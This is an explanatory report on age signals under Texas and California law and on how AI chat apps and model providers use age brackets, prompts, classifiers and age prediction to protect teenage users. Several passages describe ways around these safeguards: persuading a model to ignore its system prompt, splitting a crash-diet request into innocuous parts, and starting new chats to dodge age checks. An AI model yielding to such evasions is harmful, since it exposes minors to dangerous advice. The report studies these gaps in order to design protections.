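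Even so, a determined teenager has simple ways around the store. Besides using a browser, they can switch to a laptop, since the Act covers only mobile devices. They can also use an assistant that came preinstalled on the phone, which doesn't require consent because there is nothing to download.

### Rival stores

The Texas Act applies to small stores as well as to Apple's and Google's, but small stores have fewer resources. Winecoff and Cooper explain that Apple prohibits other companies' stores on iPhones in most jurisdictions, while Google allows them on Android but makes them so inconvenient that few people use them. The EU's Digital Markets Act, new rules in Japan and lawsuits by the games company Epic are pushing both companies to loosen these restrictions.

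A rival store does not usually come with the phone. Apple and Google also have a competitive reason to refuse it access to the operating system's accounts, which can already hold the child's age and the link to a parent. If either refuses, the rival would have to verify ages and parents itself, and families would have to repeat the process for each store they use. California's law entitles stores to get the user's age bracket from the operating system, which removes some of this work. Winecoff and Cooper warn that even in California, a store with its own accounts may have to ask users to take an extra step to link those accounts to the ones on the device.

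Timing can put rival stores at a further disadvantage. Bills in New York and Michigan would place duties on stores at device setup, when a rival store may not be installed yet. Texas avoids this by starting the duty when the user opens an account with the store.

App developers face a similar obstacle on Android. The terms in Google's *Play Age Signals overview* restrict the interface to apps that Google Play updates. If the family got the calorie app from another store, its developer would need that store's signal, even if Google had already verified the child's age on the same phone. If the developer offered the app through both stores, it might receive two different ages for one person, and the Texas Act has no rule for choosing between them.

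## Applications: turning a signal into model behavior

An age bracket changes a model's answers only if a developer writes software that uses it. The enacted text of California's Act, on CalMatters, requires developers to use the signal "to comply with applicable law" but does not specify what an app should do differently for a 15-year-old. Other laws, including some on chatbots, specify part of this. Kelley Drye notes that California places much more of the compliance work on app developers than Texas and Utah do.

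In a typical chat app, the phone passes the bracket to the developer's server, which saves it with the user's account. The server looks up the bracket each time the user sends a message. It can then change what it sends to the model, choose another model, or check the reply before the user sees it.

### Six ways to apply a bracket

The cheapest method is to change the system prompt. The server keeps one version for adults and one for minors, and sends the right one with each message. Because the model interprets the instruction, a single sentence can cover requests the developer didn't anticipate. But the rest of the conversation also affects the model's response. A user may persuade the model to ignore the instruction, for example by claiming that a doctor ordered a diet, and the instruction can lose influence as the conversation gets longer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, may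 give organizations that serve minors a child-safety system prompt. It warns that such measures are "not infallible" and tells organizations to combine them with their own safety features.

A developer can also send minors' messages to a different model, perhaps one trained to be more cautious. Users cannot change this by arguing with the model, because the server selects the model before any model reads the message. The developer then has to test and update two models. If the cautious model is also less capable, teenagers will get more careful answers on topics such as dieting but worse help with schoolwork such as algebra.

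Disabling a feature is more reliable than either, since ordinary software does it. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, which compares its settings for adults and teenagers, teenagers see no advertising, and safe search is on by default in its Atlas browser. In its video app Sora, adults cannot start direct messages with teenagers, and infinite scroll is off by default. This approach works only when the risk is in a feature that the developer can separate from the rest of the product. The calorie app can hide its goal-weight screen from minors, but its assistant can still give diet advice in any conversation.

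A classifier is software that sorts text into categories, such as "encourages extreme dieting" and "harmless". It can check the user's message before it reaches the model, the model's reply before it reaches the user, or both. If a user persuades the main model to write something harmful, a classifier that checks replies can still catch it. Classifiers miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text, such as a question about whether a friend's crash diet is dangerous.

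The developer also has to act on the result. Adam Raine was a 16-year-old ChatGPT user whose parents sued OpenAI after his death. According to GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles*, the litigation reportedly revealed that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 self-harm messages without interrupting the conversation. If that account is right, nobody had connected the flags to anything that would stop the chat.

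Session limits cap a user's time or number of messages, or interrupt a long conversation with a reminder to take a break. They address harm that checking a single message can't detect because it builds up over hours, such as lost sleep or growing dependence on a companion chatbot. They don't prevent harm from a short exchange, such as a request for a 900-calorie diet. A limit can also cut a teenager off in the middle of a crisis, so it needs an exception for crises.

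Finally, the app can alert a parent, who can do things that software can't, such as sit down with the child or call a doctor. The app needs to know who the parent is, but California's signal contains only an age bracket, so the developer must build a separate system for linking parents to children. Teenagers who expect an alert may take their question to another chatbot, and some teenagers' problems are partly caused by the parent who would be alerted.

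### The diet request with a different system prompt

The calorie app's developer might add a few lines to the system prompt for minors, instructing the model not to set calorie targets or write weight-loss meal plans, to briefly explain why, and to keep answering ordinary questions about food. When the 15-year-old asks for a 900-calorie-a-day diet, a model that follows these instructions declines, explains that the diet is risky for someone who is still growing, and offers to help plan regular meals. It would probably do the same if the user asked how to "eat like a ballerina" before a school dance, although no list of banned phrases would include that.

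Suppose the user then asks for a 300-calorie breakfast, lunch and dinner in separate requests over the day. Each request looks ordinary. The model may detect that the meals add up to 900 calories, or it may answer all three, especially if the app starts a new conversation each time.

The app's developer is better placed to catch this than the model provider, because the app keeps a log of the user's meals. With only that log and the user's age bracket, a few lines of ordinary code, without AI, could add up the day's planned calories and hold back any suggestion that would leave a minor far below a safe total.

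### OpenAI's policies for a teen-safety classifier

A developer who wants a classifier must first define what it should catch. To help with this, OpenAI published six policies on March 24, 2026, announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful ideas about the body, dangerous activities such as viral challenges, romantic or violent role-play, and products with a minimum age. OpenAI had help from Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, and everyone.AI, which studies how AI affects children.

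The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers amid mounting lawsuits* connects the release to a year of lawsuits by the families of young people who died after long exchanges with ChatGPT. Yet none of the six policies is explicitly about suicide or self-harm. The policy on dangerous activities may cover part of that subject, but developers shouldn't assume the pack deals with the kind of conversation that led to the lawsuits.

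OpenAI wrote the policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model it released in October 2025 in two sizes, under a license that lets anyone download, modify and run it. Developers traditionally train a classifier on many examples that people have labeled, and have to label and train again when the rules change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that this model instead reads the developer's policy when it classifies a piece of text, and reasons about how the policy applies. Because the policy is a prompt, a developer can change the classifier by editing the policy.

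Under OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, the developer picks the policy that matches the risk and sends it to gpt-oss-safeguard with the text to check. The policy contains labels with examples, and the model assigns the label that fits. The developer's own code then turns the label into an action, such as blocking a reply, queuing it for human review, or only recording it. OpenAI expects developers to adapt the wording to their product. Each policy comes with test examples so they can measure whether an edit made the classifier better or worse.

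None of these steps takes the user's age as an input. The policies assume that the reader is a teenager, so the server uses the age bracket one step earlier, to decide whose messages to check. A developer who leaves the policies unchanged will apply the same rules to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old.

OpenAI reports no test results for the six policies in the announcement or the instructions. A developer therefore can't tell in advance how often the body-ideals policy misses a crash diet or flags a harmless question. The developer can measure this with the test examples, but only for text that resembles them, and teenagers who use a particular calorie app may write quite differently.

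OpenAI's rules for how ChatGPT should treat teenagers have a similar gap. GuardML notes that OpenAI published them without test figures specific to minors. It quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that intentions are "just words" unless the company measures how the model behaves.

OpenAI calls the pack a starting point and leaves much to the developer, including product design, user controls and monitoring. It acknowledges that the policies do not reflect all of its internal safeguards, so a teenager could get weaker protection in an app that relies on the pack than in ChatGPT itself. The six policies mostly cover content. Everyone.AI wrote a separate policy on behavior, which covers risks such as overreliance on a chatbot, something a model can encourage over weeks without writing a single message that breaks a content rule.

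In the calorie app, the server could check the 15-year-old's message against the body-ideals policy before sending it to the main model. A clear request for 900 calories a day should be easy to catch, and the app could then show a reply the developer wrote in advance with a dietitian. If the user disguises the request, a second check on the model's reply may still catch a meal plan that adds up to 900 calories a day. But three separate requests for 300-calorie meals could still get through if the server checks only one message at a time. Including the recent conversation in each check would help, although it takes more computing.

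The classifier can also cause harm by being too strict. Suppose the teenager writes that they have been eating 900 calories a day and feel dizzy. The message mentions the same number and behavior, but blocking it would be about the worst response because the user is describing a medical problem. The developer needs to send such a message to the model with instructions to respond carefully, or show the user where to get help.

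### The relay problem

The developer can run the classifier on its own server, so nobody else has to learn the user's age bracket. If the developer instead puts the bracket in a system prompt for a model rented from another company, that company receives it too, and California's Act limits what can pass between the two companies.

Developers may not pass the signal to any third party "for a purpose not required by" the Act. The model provider can't get the age bracket from the operating system or the store either, unless another law requires it to ask. A model inside the calorie app is at most a component, which the Act does not count as an application.

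That ban on requests mentions only operating system providers and stores. The model provider could therefore ask the app's developer for the bracket without breaking it. Whether the developer may answer depends on the sharing limit, and the Act neither defines "third party" nor lists the purposes it requires. This leaves at least four readings:

1. **No sharing of the bracket.** The Act requires developers to request the signal and treat it as the main indicator of age. It never requires them to send it to a model provider, so they may not. Legislative staff seem to have read the original law this way. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 1856, from April 2026, they paraphrased it as barring developers from sharing the signal "with a third party not required by the Act".
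2. **Sharing to comply with another law.** The Act tells developers to use the signal to comply with applicable law. If a law restricts what a chatbot may tell minors, and the developer relies on a rented model to follow it, sending the bracket arguably serves a purpose that the Act requires.
3. **Sharing with a contractor.** A model provider that processes messages only on the developer's behalf may not be a "third party" at all.
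4. **Sending something other than the signal.** The Act defines the signal as age data that an operating system or interface sends to an app. An instruction that the developer writes, such as "do not give weight-loss plans", is arguably something else.

The second reading has some support in the Act's history. The California Legislature's *AB 1043* analysis explains that the state's privacy law protects minors' data only if a business actually knows their age, and that an age signal could provide this knowledge. The floor analysis quoted by LexBlog likewise describes the signal as missing infrastructure for enforcing laws that protect minors. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Age Verification Bill Advances to Governor Newsom*, a law firm's summary of the original bill, describes the limit as a ban on sharing for purposes "unrelated to compliance with the bill". This is looser than the Act's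 wording, since sharing can be related to compliance without being required for it.

Even if this reading is right, it would not help a developer who wants gentler diet advice for teenagers only as good practice. The reading is also weaker when the developer could obey the law without sending the bracket, for example by sending only an instruction.

The third reading is based on the California Consumer Privacy Act, whose definition of "third party" excludes a company's service providers. The Digital Age Assurance Act does not adopt that definition, so a court might or might not apply it. The contract between developer and provider would matter a great deal. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement promises to use customers' content only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, unless the customer agrees to other uses.

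Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google does not use paying customers' prompts to improve its products. If a developer uses the free service, Google may use the prompts, including system instructions, to develop its own products, and human reviewers may read them. A developer who put a user's age bracket into a free-tier prompt would therefore have difficulty describing Google as only a contractor.

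The fourth reading is persuasive for an instruction about diets, but less so for a sentence such as "the user is 13 to 15", which gives all the information in the signal. If rewording the signal were enough to avoid the limit, the limit would forbid almost nothing.

The Act takes effect in January 2027, so no court has yet chosen among these readings. Until one does, a developer who sends the age bracket itself to an outside model provider takes a legal risk that a developer with its own model avoids. For example, when a teenager opens the ChatGPT app, OpenAI receives the signal and also runs the model, so it doesn't need to share the bracket with anyone.

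### Sending the bracket or only the instructions

If the law allowed an app to send the user's age bracket to the model provider, the provider could apply its own rules for minors to every topic, including ones the app's developer had not considered, and could improve those rules without any work by the developer. OpenAI already has principles for users aged 13 to 17, described in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), but they set out how ChatGPT should treat teenagers. A developer who rents a model can't assume that mentioning an age in the prompt will produce the same treatment.

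OpenAI's sample API request has no field for age, so the age bracket would go into the prompt as a sentence. The model's response to it would depend on its training. In the diet experiment by Bilen and colleagues, every request included the age, and the chatbots still proposed far too little food.

An instruction specifies what the model should do, which leaves less room for this kind of failure, and it can reveal less about the user. But the developer has to foresee the problem. The calorie app's developer will think of crash diets but may forget about laxatives or diet pills, and is even less likely to plan for a teenager who asks the food assistant about alcohol.

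Instructions can also reveal a user's age. If the server sends "follow the rules for teenagers" only for minors, the provider can infer that the user is one. Anthropic's child-safety prompt would have the same effect if a developer used it only for users under 18. Developers can reduce this disclosure by using the same instruction for several groups. The calorie app could forbid weight-loss plans for minors, pregnant users and underweight adults. The provider would then see the restriction without knowing which reason applied.

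The developer could also send neither. The server would ask the provider for an ordinary reply, check it with gpt-oss-safeguard on the developer's own computers, and discard it if it broke the teen policy. The provider would learn nothing about the user's age from this. But the check can only accept or reject a reply, and one that passes may still be written for an adult. For a small app today, narrow instructions plus a local check look like the best choice. The instructions make most replies suitable, and the check catches some of those that aren't. The combination also carries little risk under any of the four readings, as long as the instructions don't disclose the bracket.

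### What model providers require of apps for minors

Before choosing any of these methods, a developer has to find a provider that allows minors to use the app. Google's terms for the Gemini API, effective March 23, 2026, forbid its use in apps or websites directed toward people under 18 or "likely to be accessed by" them. A calorie tracker with many teenage users would probably break this rule.

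An age signal makes the rule harder to ignore, because a developer who receives the 13 to 15 bracket for hundreds of users can't plausibly claim that minors are unlikely to use the app. Sending those users to another company's model might not solve the problem, because the rule applies to the whole app and minors would still be using it. The developer may have to keep minors out, publish a separate app for adults, or change providers. Google says these terms don't cover direct use of its cloud platform, which has its own terms.

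Anthropic allows apps for minors, but its *Usage Policy* requires them to follow the company's guidelines for organizations serving minors. The guidelines list age verification, content filtering, monitoring, and educational material on safe use as possible safeguards. Organizations are responsible for obeying child-privacy law and must tell users that they are talking to an AI. Anthropic audits organizations periodically and may suspend the accounts of those that keep breaking the rules or refuse to add safeguards when asked.

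The guidelines are unclear about how strong the age check must be. They mention "age verification systems to ensure only intended users can access the product", but California's age bracket is based on an age that nobody has checked. A developer who relies on that bracket would comply with California's law but might not satisfy Anthropic. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* says the company "requires" the safeguards, while the guidelines mostly use "should" and list the safeguards as examples.

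Some of Anthropic's rules apply whatever the user's age. The Usage Policy bans content that promotes eating disorders, including requests for methods of restriction. The teenager's request for 900 calories a day could fall under this ban, depending on its wording, even if the developer sends no age bracket or special instruction. The policy allows general education about nutrition, so the app can still offer that.

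The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids customers from letting minors use its services without a parent or guardian's consent. It makes customers responsible for what users do through their apps and for deciding whether the model's output is appropriate. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, also require developers to follow the API documentation.

OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* barred customers from sending it personal information about children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent if that was different. The 2025 agreement omits this wording, although OpenAI keeps it in the terms for developers whose apps run inside ChatGPT. An API developer with users under 13 therefore faces one fewer contractual restriction, but still needs a parent's consent.

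California's signal can't show whether a parent has given permission. A parent who enters a birth date while setting up a phone hasn't agreed to any particular app, and the developer receives an age bracket with no record of consent. The calorie app's developer would learn that a user is between 13 and 15, which means OpenAI's contract requires a parent's permission, but would still have to find the parent and ask. In Texas, the app store tells the developer whether a parent approved the download. That may be enough for OpenAI, although a parent who approved a calorie tracker may not have known it contained a chatbot.

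## Model providers: inferring the user from accounts and conversations

OpenAI can have far more evidence about a user in ChatGPT than in another company's app, even when both use the same model. If a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT for a 900-calorie diet, OpenAI may already have months of that user's conversations. If the teenager instead asks in a calorie app that uses OpenAI's model, OpenAI receives the message, the developer's system prompt and perhaps a hashed identifier.

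A provider's own chatbot usually comes with an account, which includes a creation date, the age the user typed at sign-up, a record of when and how they chat and, for subscribers, a payment card. The provider can guess the user's age from these without waiting for a signal from the phone or app store. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* argues that ChatGPT needs age estimates because it can't rely on an app store gate, card check or parental control on the device. Texas and California are starting to change this for the phone app by requiring age signals, but those signals don't reach ChatGPT in a browser.

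### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists among its inputs the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. A current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. Neither list includes payment or gives the weight of each signal. A user who is inactive during school hours and asks about algebra every evening is more likely to be a minor, though a tutor might show a similar pattern.

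OpenAI treats ChatGPT users as teenagers if they say they are between 13 and 17. It can also do so when they give an adult birth date, if its age prediction indicates that they are under 18. A child therefore has more difficulty passing as an adult on ChatGPT than on an app that relies on a birth date alone, because the child must use the account like an adult as well as enter a false birth year.

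When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, or has incomplete information, it defaults to the safer, teenage version. Applied strictly, this rule would put every new user in that version, because a new account has almost no history. OpenAI doesn't publish how confident it must be, so outsiders can't tell how many adults the default affects.

The prediction can also change, and OpenAI may then move an account from the adult version to the teenage one. The account stays active, and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. New behavior can therefore correct an early mistake, an advantage over relying on an age bracket from account setup. But an adult can lose features without changing any settings.

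Users appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI a birth date or an estimated age, but not the ID or the selfie. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting that user's age. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* notes that Roblox, Substack and Reddit use Persona too, so these services don't each have to collect documents themselves.

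Adults moved to the teenage version by a new prediction can appeal at any time. Some other accounts can't access verification, and OpenAI tells their owners to check whether the process opens in a browser. A larger limitation is that a 15-year-old placed in the adult version has no reason to appeal. OpenAI will therefore hear about many of the adults it wrongly restricts but few of the minors it mistakes for adults, unless it looks for those minors in some other way.

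### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI gave the teenage version a name and more features. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the company automatically places users in this version if it predicts that they are under 18 or if they state an age between 13 and 17. This version reduces graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or violent role-play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. A request for a 900-calorie-a-day diet falls under the last category.

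Much of the launch concerned schoolwork. Study Mode, which already existed, takes students through a problem with guiding questions. In the teenage version, a new reminder can direct students to Study Mode when they seem to want a finished assignment, and teenagers or parents can set hours when the mode is on by default. OpenAI also added notifications related to eating disorders for parents who have linked their account to their teenager's, though parents cannot read the conversations.

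The homework features make false rejections more noticeable than a content filter alone would. A 30-year-old whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager may never ask for graphic violence, but could well ask for a finished answer and get guiding questions instead.

### The one reported error rate

OpenAI says in its announcements and help page that age prediction is imperfect, but gives no error rates. The best available figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The figure emerged in a dispute over OpenAI's plan to let adults generate erotic content, which the company then delayed.

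If the rate held for ordinary use, about one teenager in eight would get the adult version. The number is hard to judge without the share of adults whom the system treats as minors, because a system that treated everyone as a minor would never give a teenager the adult version. Such a predictor normally produces a probability, and the company chooses the cutoff above which it treats someone as a minor. Lowering the cutoff catches more teenagers but also restricts more adults. OpenAI says it keeps refining the system, so the rate may have changed since.

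The same error rate matters more for some features than for others. A teenager missed by age prediction still has the model's ordinary safeguards if the prediction is used only to add extra caution about dieting, but gets access to erotic content if the prediction is the only check.

### What other providers do

Google has more data than OpenAI for estimating a user's age. In 2025, it announced a test in the United States of models that estimate whether a user is under 18 from search history, YouTube viewing and the age of the account, according to Tech Policy Press. Someone who has used Google for years has a much longer history there than in a chatbot they opened last month. The drawback is that Google's estimate draws on searches and videos that have nothing to do with the chatbot.

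Anthropic does not allow people under 18 to use Claude, its chatbot. The Verge Today reports that the company flags users who identify themselves as minors in a chat, disables underage accounts, and has been developing a system to detect subtler signs of age in conversation. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, long allowed teenagers but closed its open-ended chats to them in November 2025. It combined its own model for estimating age with outside checks.

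A ban on minors makes both kinds of error more harmful. An adult mistaken for a teenager loses some content and features at OpenAI but may lose their account at Anthropic. A 15-year-old who mentions their age can get more suitable answers from ChatGPT but lose access to Claude. Teenagers who know this have good reason not to mention their age, so the model has less information about the minors who remain.

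### Rules for a possible minor

Knowing a user's age helps only if the model has rules for using that information. OpenAI sets these rules in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In December 2025, it added Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17. These commit OpenAI to putting teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encouraging them to seek support from people offline, being open about expectations, and treating them neither as small children nor as adults.

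Under the rules, according to CDO Magazine, models should avoid immersive romantic role-play with teenagers and first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic. The August 2026 update added that ChatGPT should not use any romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. OpenAI also began including tests of its models on under-18 standards, covering self-harm, eating disorders and other sensitive subjects, in the reports that accompany new models. This partly answers Adler's complaint that intentions without measurements are only words. The tests measure how a model behaves once it is supposed to follow the teenage rules, but not how often real teenagers get those rules.

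Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behavior the company wants from its model and plays a large part in training it. Under it, Claude should by default treat a user as an adult member of the public. If there are signs that the user is a minor, Claude should take that likelihood into account and adapt its answers, but it should not make unfounded assumptions about age from indirect or inconclusive evidence.

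OpenAI uses a separate predictor to decide which accounts belong to teenagers, and the model then follows the rules for each account. Anthropic has the model itself do part of the verifier's job, again in each conversation. Anthropic's rule has the advantage of working wherever Claude does, including in another company's app, because it needs only the text. OpenAI's predictor needs an account history and covers only ChatGPT's consumer plans.

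A model's judgment can vary from one chat to the next. Common Sense Media found that Claude often asked users to confirm their age before discussing mental health, relationships or sexual content, and could use earlier parts of a conversation to decide whether to ask. But it did not do this consistently, and users could get around the check by starting a new chat. Testers who had shown signs of suicidal thinking in one chat could still get detailed information about harmful substances in another. Even when Claude did check, some answers were too complex or too mature for teenagers. An age category attached to the account would still apply in a new chat, though it could be wrong.

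The two rules also differ when there is little evidence of the user's age. OpenAI says it errs toward treating the user as a teenager, while under Anthropic's constitution Claude starts by assuming the user is an adult. Each default suits the company's product. OpenAI admits teenagers and has a version for them, which it can give to users whose age is uncertain. Anthropic's own app is meant only for adults, and most businesses that pay to use Claude would object if it treated their customers as children without good reason.

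### How a model reads age from text

Both a conversation-level check and a predictor that considers topics depend on how much a person's words reveal. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) drew wide attention to the possibility of inferring personal traits from text. Staab and colleagues gave language models posts from real Reddit users and asked for traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a writer complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", a maneuver strongly associated with Melbourne.

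*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes the method as a prompt made up of an opening instruction, the person's text and a closing instruction to name the traits. The model doesn't have to be trained for the task because it has already learned which people tend to mention hook turns, homeroom or a mortgage.

Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for the same information inside a model. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of different ages, genders, education levels and incomes. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict each trait from the internal numbers of Llama-2-Chat-13B. Some of the probes were right 94 to 98% of the time. They took this as evidence that the model represents its user internally, and used a second set of probes to steer the model. If such a representation exists, a provider could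 estimate a user's age from those numbers while the model runs, without prompting the model for it.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) casts doubt on that evidence. It compares the probes with a baseline that uses only the wording of the same role-played conversations. Both score 0.98 for age, and their scores differ by at most 0.02 for education and gender. The role-players had made their characters so obvious that the wording alone revealed these traits, and the probes may have recovered nothing more. This doesn't prove that the model lacks a representation of its user. Testing that would require conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the trait.

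Inferring traits from real conversations is much harder. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used about 8,000 chats whose writers had reported their own traits. They asked Kimi K2.6, a leading Chinese model, to sort each writer into one of three age groups. It got 50.5% right, while always guessing the largest group would have got 52.8%. Kimi did beat that baseline for gender and English proficiency. Probes on two smaller models usually did better than guessing, but not by enough to be useful. The writers were all adults, so the study does not show how well a model separates a 15-year-old from a 25-year-old, which may be easier than separating a 30-year-old from a 40-year-old.

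A longer chat history makes it easier to infer who a user is. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) removed every explicit self-description from users' chat logs and had Llama 3.3 70B guess from what remained. The study scored the guesses with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses members of a group or wrongly includes others.

| Trait | Llama 3.3 70B | Always guessing the largest group |
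|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |

Age was the hardest of the three traits to infer and took the longest. The language model needed a median of 70% of a user's messages before its answer on age became correct and stayed correct. A conventional classifier using features of the logs scored 0.48 on age, almost as well as the language model.

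People also reveal far more in some conversations than in others. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) used a model to extract personal details from 240 synthetic conversations. The model found an average of nine details per conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. Those conversations resemble therapy sessions, where people explain their circumstances and tend to state their age. A request for a diet plan contains much less personal information, and the model in the calorie app may have to answer after only one short message.

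Adding images can make a model much better at inferring who a user is. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models on synthetic profiles. From text alone, their scores for guessing age ranged from about 3 to 13 out of 100. Adding images raised the average score for guessing sex from 19 to 93. This suggests that the model could learn more about the user from a progress photo in the calorie app than from weeks of logged meals.

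### Detecting minors in particular

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, worked on the position a provider is in when it serves another company's app. They assumed that the system had no account information, ID, face or device data, only the dialogue. Their method wraps a model in a fixed procedure:

1. Decide whether there is good reason to ask about age at all. One mention of school or family is not enough.
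2. Attach each clue to the right person, so that "my son has exams" counts as evidence about the son.
3. Back each clue with a short quotation from the current conversation.
4. Weigh the clues for and against, and return an answer with a confidence score.

On 1,665 test dialogues in which nobody stated an age, the procedure reached an F1 of 0.92 for minors, compared with 0.86 when the researchers asked the same model directly. It found about 90% of the minors and wrongly flagged roughly 6% of the adults. Most of the improvement came from flagging fewer adults who sounded young. Fifty adult readers got 73% right on 40 dialogues that the researchers had weighted toward difficult cases.

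These are good results, but the dialogues were synthetic and in Chinese, and half of the speakers were minors. In the role-played conversations that *How High Is 0.6?* examined, the wording alone revealed the users' traits, and real teenagers may be less obvious. The procedure also treats a speaker as an adult when the evidence is insufficient. Zhang and colleagues stress that this doesn't verify adulthood, and they suggest that a real system could ask for clarification or apply a cautious policy instead. In an embedded app, a rule that treated every unclear user as a minor would restrict nearly everyone, because most short conversations contain no clue to age.

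A model that infers age from writing can mistake a teenager for an adult. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and guarded. DeepSeek V4 assigned it to an adult in 38 of 42 trials, while Claude Fable 5 got it right in 33 of 36. But when Lee asked the models to estimate age without a list to choose from, Fable 5 came close in only 26% of trials, and three of the models never did.

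Three texts can't establish how often this happens, but they do show how it can happen, and a teenager writing carefully to a chatbot may sound older for the same reason as one writing for a teacher. Lee also found that for five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether they were right or higher when they were wrong. A provider that wanted to apply a safer default "when uncertain" therefore couldn't rely on the model's stated confidence.

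Young children often talk to AI systems instead of typing. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of children under 13 to three models that accept audio. The models judged the child to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. Every model that answered judged some children aged 5 to 11 to be over 18. During the study, a provider replaced one of the models with a successor that refused nearly all questions about age, which would have broken any age check a developer had built on the original model.

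A model that correctly infers a user's age may still adapt its answers less well than one that is told the age. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) scored how suitable models' answers were for children when the models had no clue to the user's age, indirect clues, or an explicit age. Indirect clues improved every model's scores, but on average only about half as much as stating the age did. With indirect clues, factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6%. An explicit age doesn't guarantee a suitable answer, as Bilen and colleagues' diet experiment showed, but it appears to work better than indirect clues, which favors having some other layer establish the age and pass it on.

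### The view from behind another company's app

A model provider that serves the calorie app could try to reconstruct some of the information about users that it has in its own chatbot. For example, if the app's developer sends safety identifiers, OpenAI could group months of one user's messages and run a predictor on them.

The evidence on long histories suggests this might work for a companion chatbot, where users talk about their lives, but it would work poorly for an app where people mostly log meals. The messages also pass through the developer's server, which may shorten them, combine them with its own text or remove personal details. The result would also arrive late, because age took the largest share of a user's history to infer. The teenager's request for 900 calories a day might come in the first week.

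Anthropic assigns this work to developers, reasoning that they can best address the risks of their own apps because they control the product's design, who uses it and the flow of content. For age, this is largely right, because the developer can ask the user or request a signal from the phone, and the provider can't. But some developers will do nothing, and the provider may then be the only company in the chain with both the means and the staff to notice a child. It would be sensible for the developer to establish the user's age where it can, and for the model to respond to clear evidence in the conversation, such as "I'm in ninth grade", whether or not the developer has planned for it. The model could also notice some signs of distress without knowing the user's age.

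### Chatbots that host other companies' apps

ChatGPT also runs other companies' apps inside its conversations, so a user might open a recipe or fitness app there. OpenAI is then in much the same position as Apple is on a phone. It has the user's account and an age category, which the app's developer lacks unless OpenAI passes them on.

In late 2025, OpenAI's documentation for developers of ChatGPT apps described an anonymous user identifier, a language setting and an approximate location that ChatGPT could send with a request, but no age field. The guidelines instead required apps to suit a general audience, including users aged 13 to 17. This avoids sharing users' ages, but it means every app must be suitable for a 13-year-old. A calorie app could not offer strict diet plans only to adults unless it asked for users' ages itself.

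Even without a signal, the host keeps some control. ChatGPT's model writes the conversation around the hosted app, so it can apply the teenage rules there, but not to what the app displays on its own screens or generates on its own server. If the 15-year-old opens a hosted diet planner, ChatGPT may decline to discuss 900 calories a day while the planner's form accepts the number.

Passing on the age category would close that gap, but California's law complicates it. Users don't download a hosted app to the phone, so its developer may have no right to request an age bracket from the operating system. OpenAI gets the bracket as the developer of the ChatGPT app, and the law's limit on sharing would apply if it forwarded the bracket to the hosted app's developer. The limit arguably doesn't cover OpenAI's own prediction, since no phone or store sent it. In practice, the two may be hard to separate,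 because OpenAI may base an account's category on the age associated with the account, a verified age or a prediction, and a single label for "teenager" would not show which one OpenAI used.

A host that did share its category should therefore attach the source, as Apple and Google do with their labels. Without the source, a hosted app could not distinguish an adult who had shown Persona an ID from a 15-year-old whom the predictor had mistaken for an adult. Every app the teenager opened inside ChatGPT would receive the same wrong category.

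## Jurisdiction: deciding whose rules apply

A Texan on holiday in Germany opens a chatbot app on a work phone. The employer routes the phone's traffic through its own network, which connects to the internet in Virginia. The app developer's server in Oregon then sends the request to a model rented from another company. The user appears to be in Germany to the operating system, in Texas to the app store, in Virginia to the app and in Oregon to the model provider.

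### Presence, residence and registration

A rule can apply to people who are in a place, people who live there, or accounts registered there. These usually coincide for someone at home, but not for a traveller.

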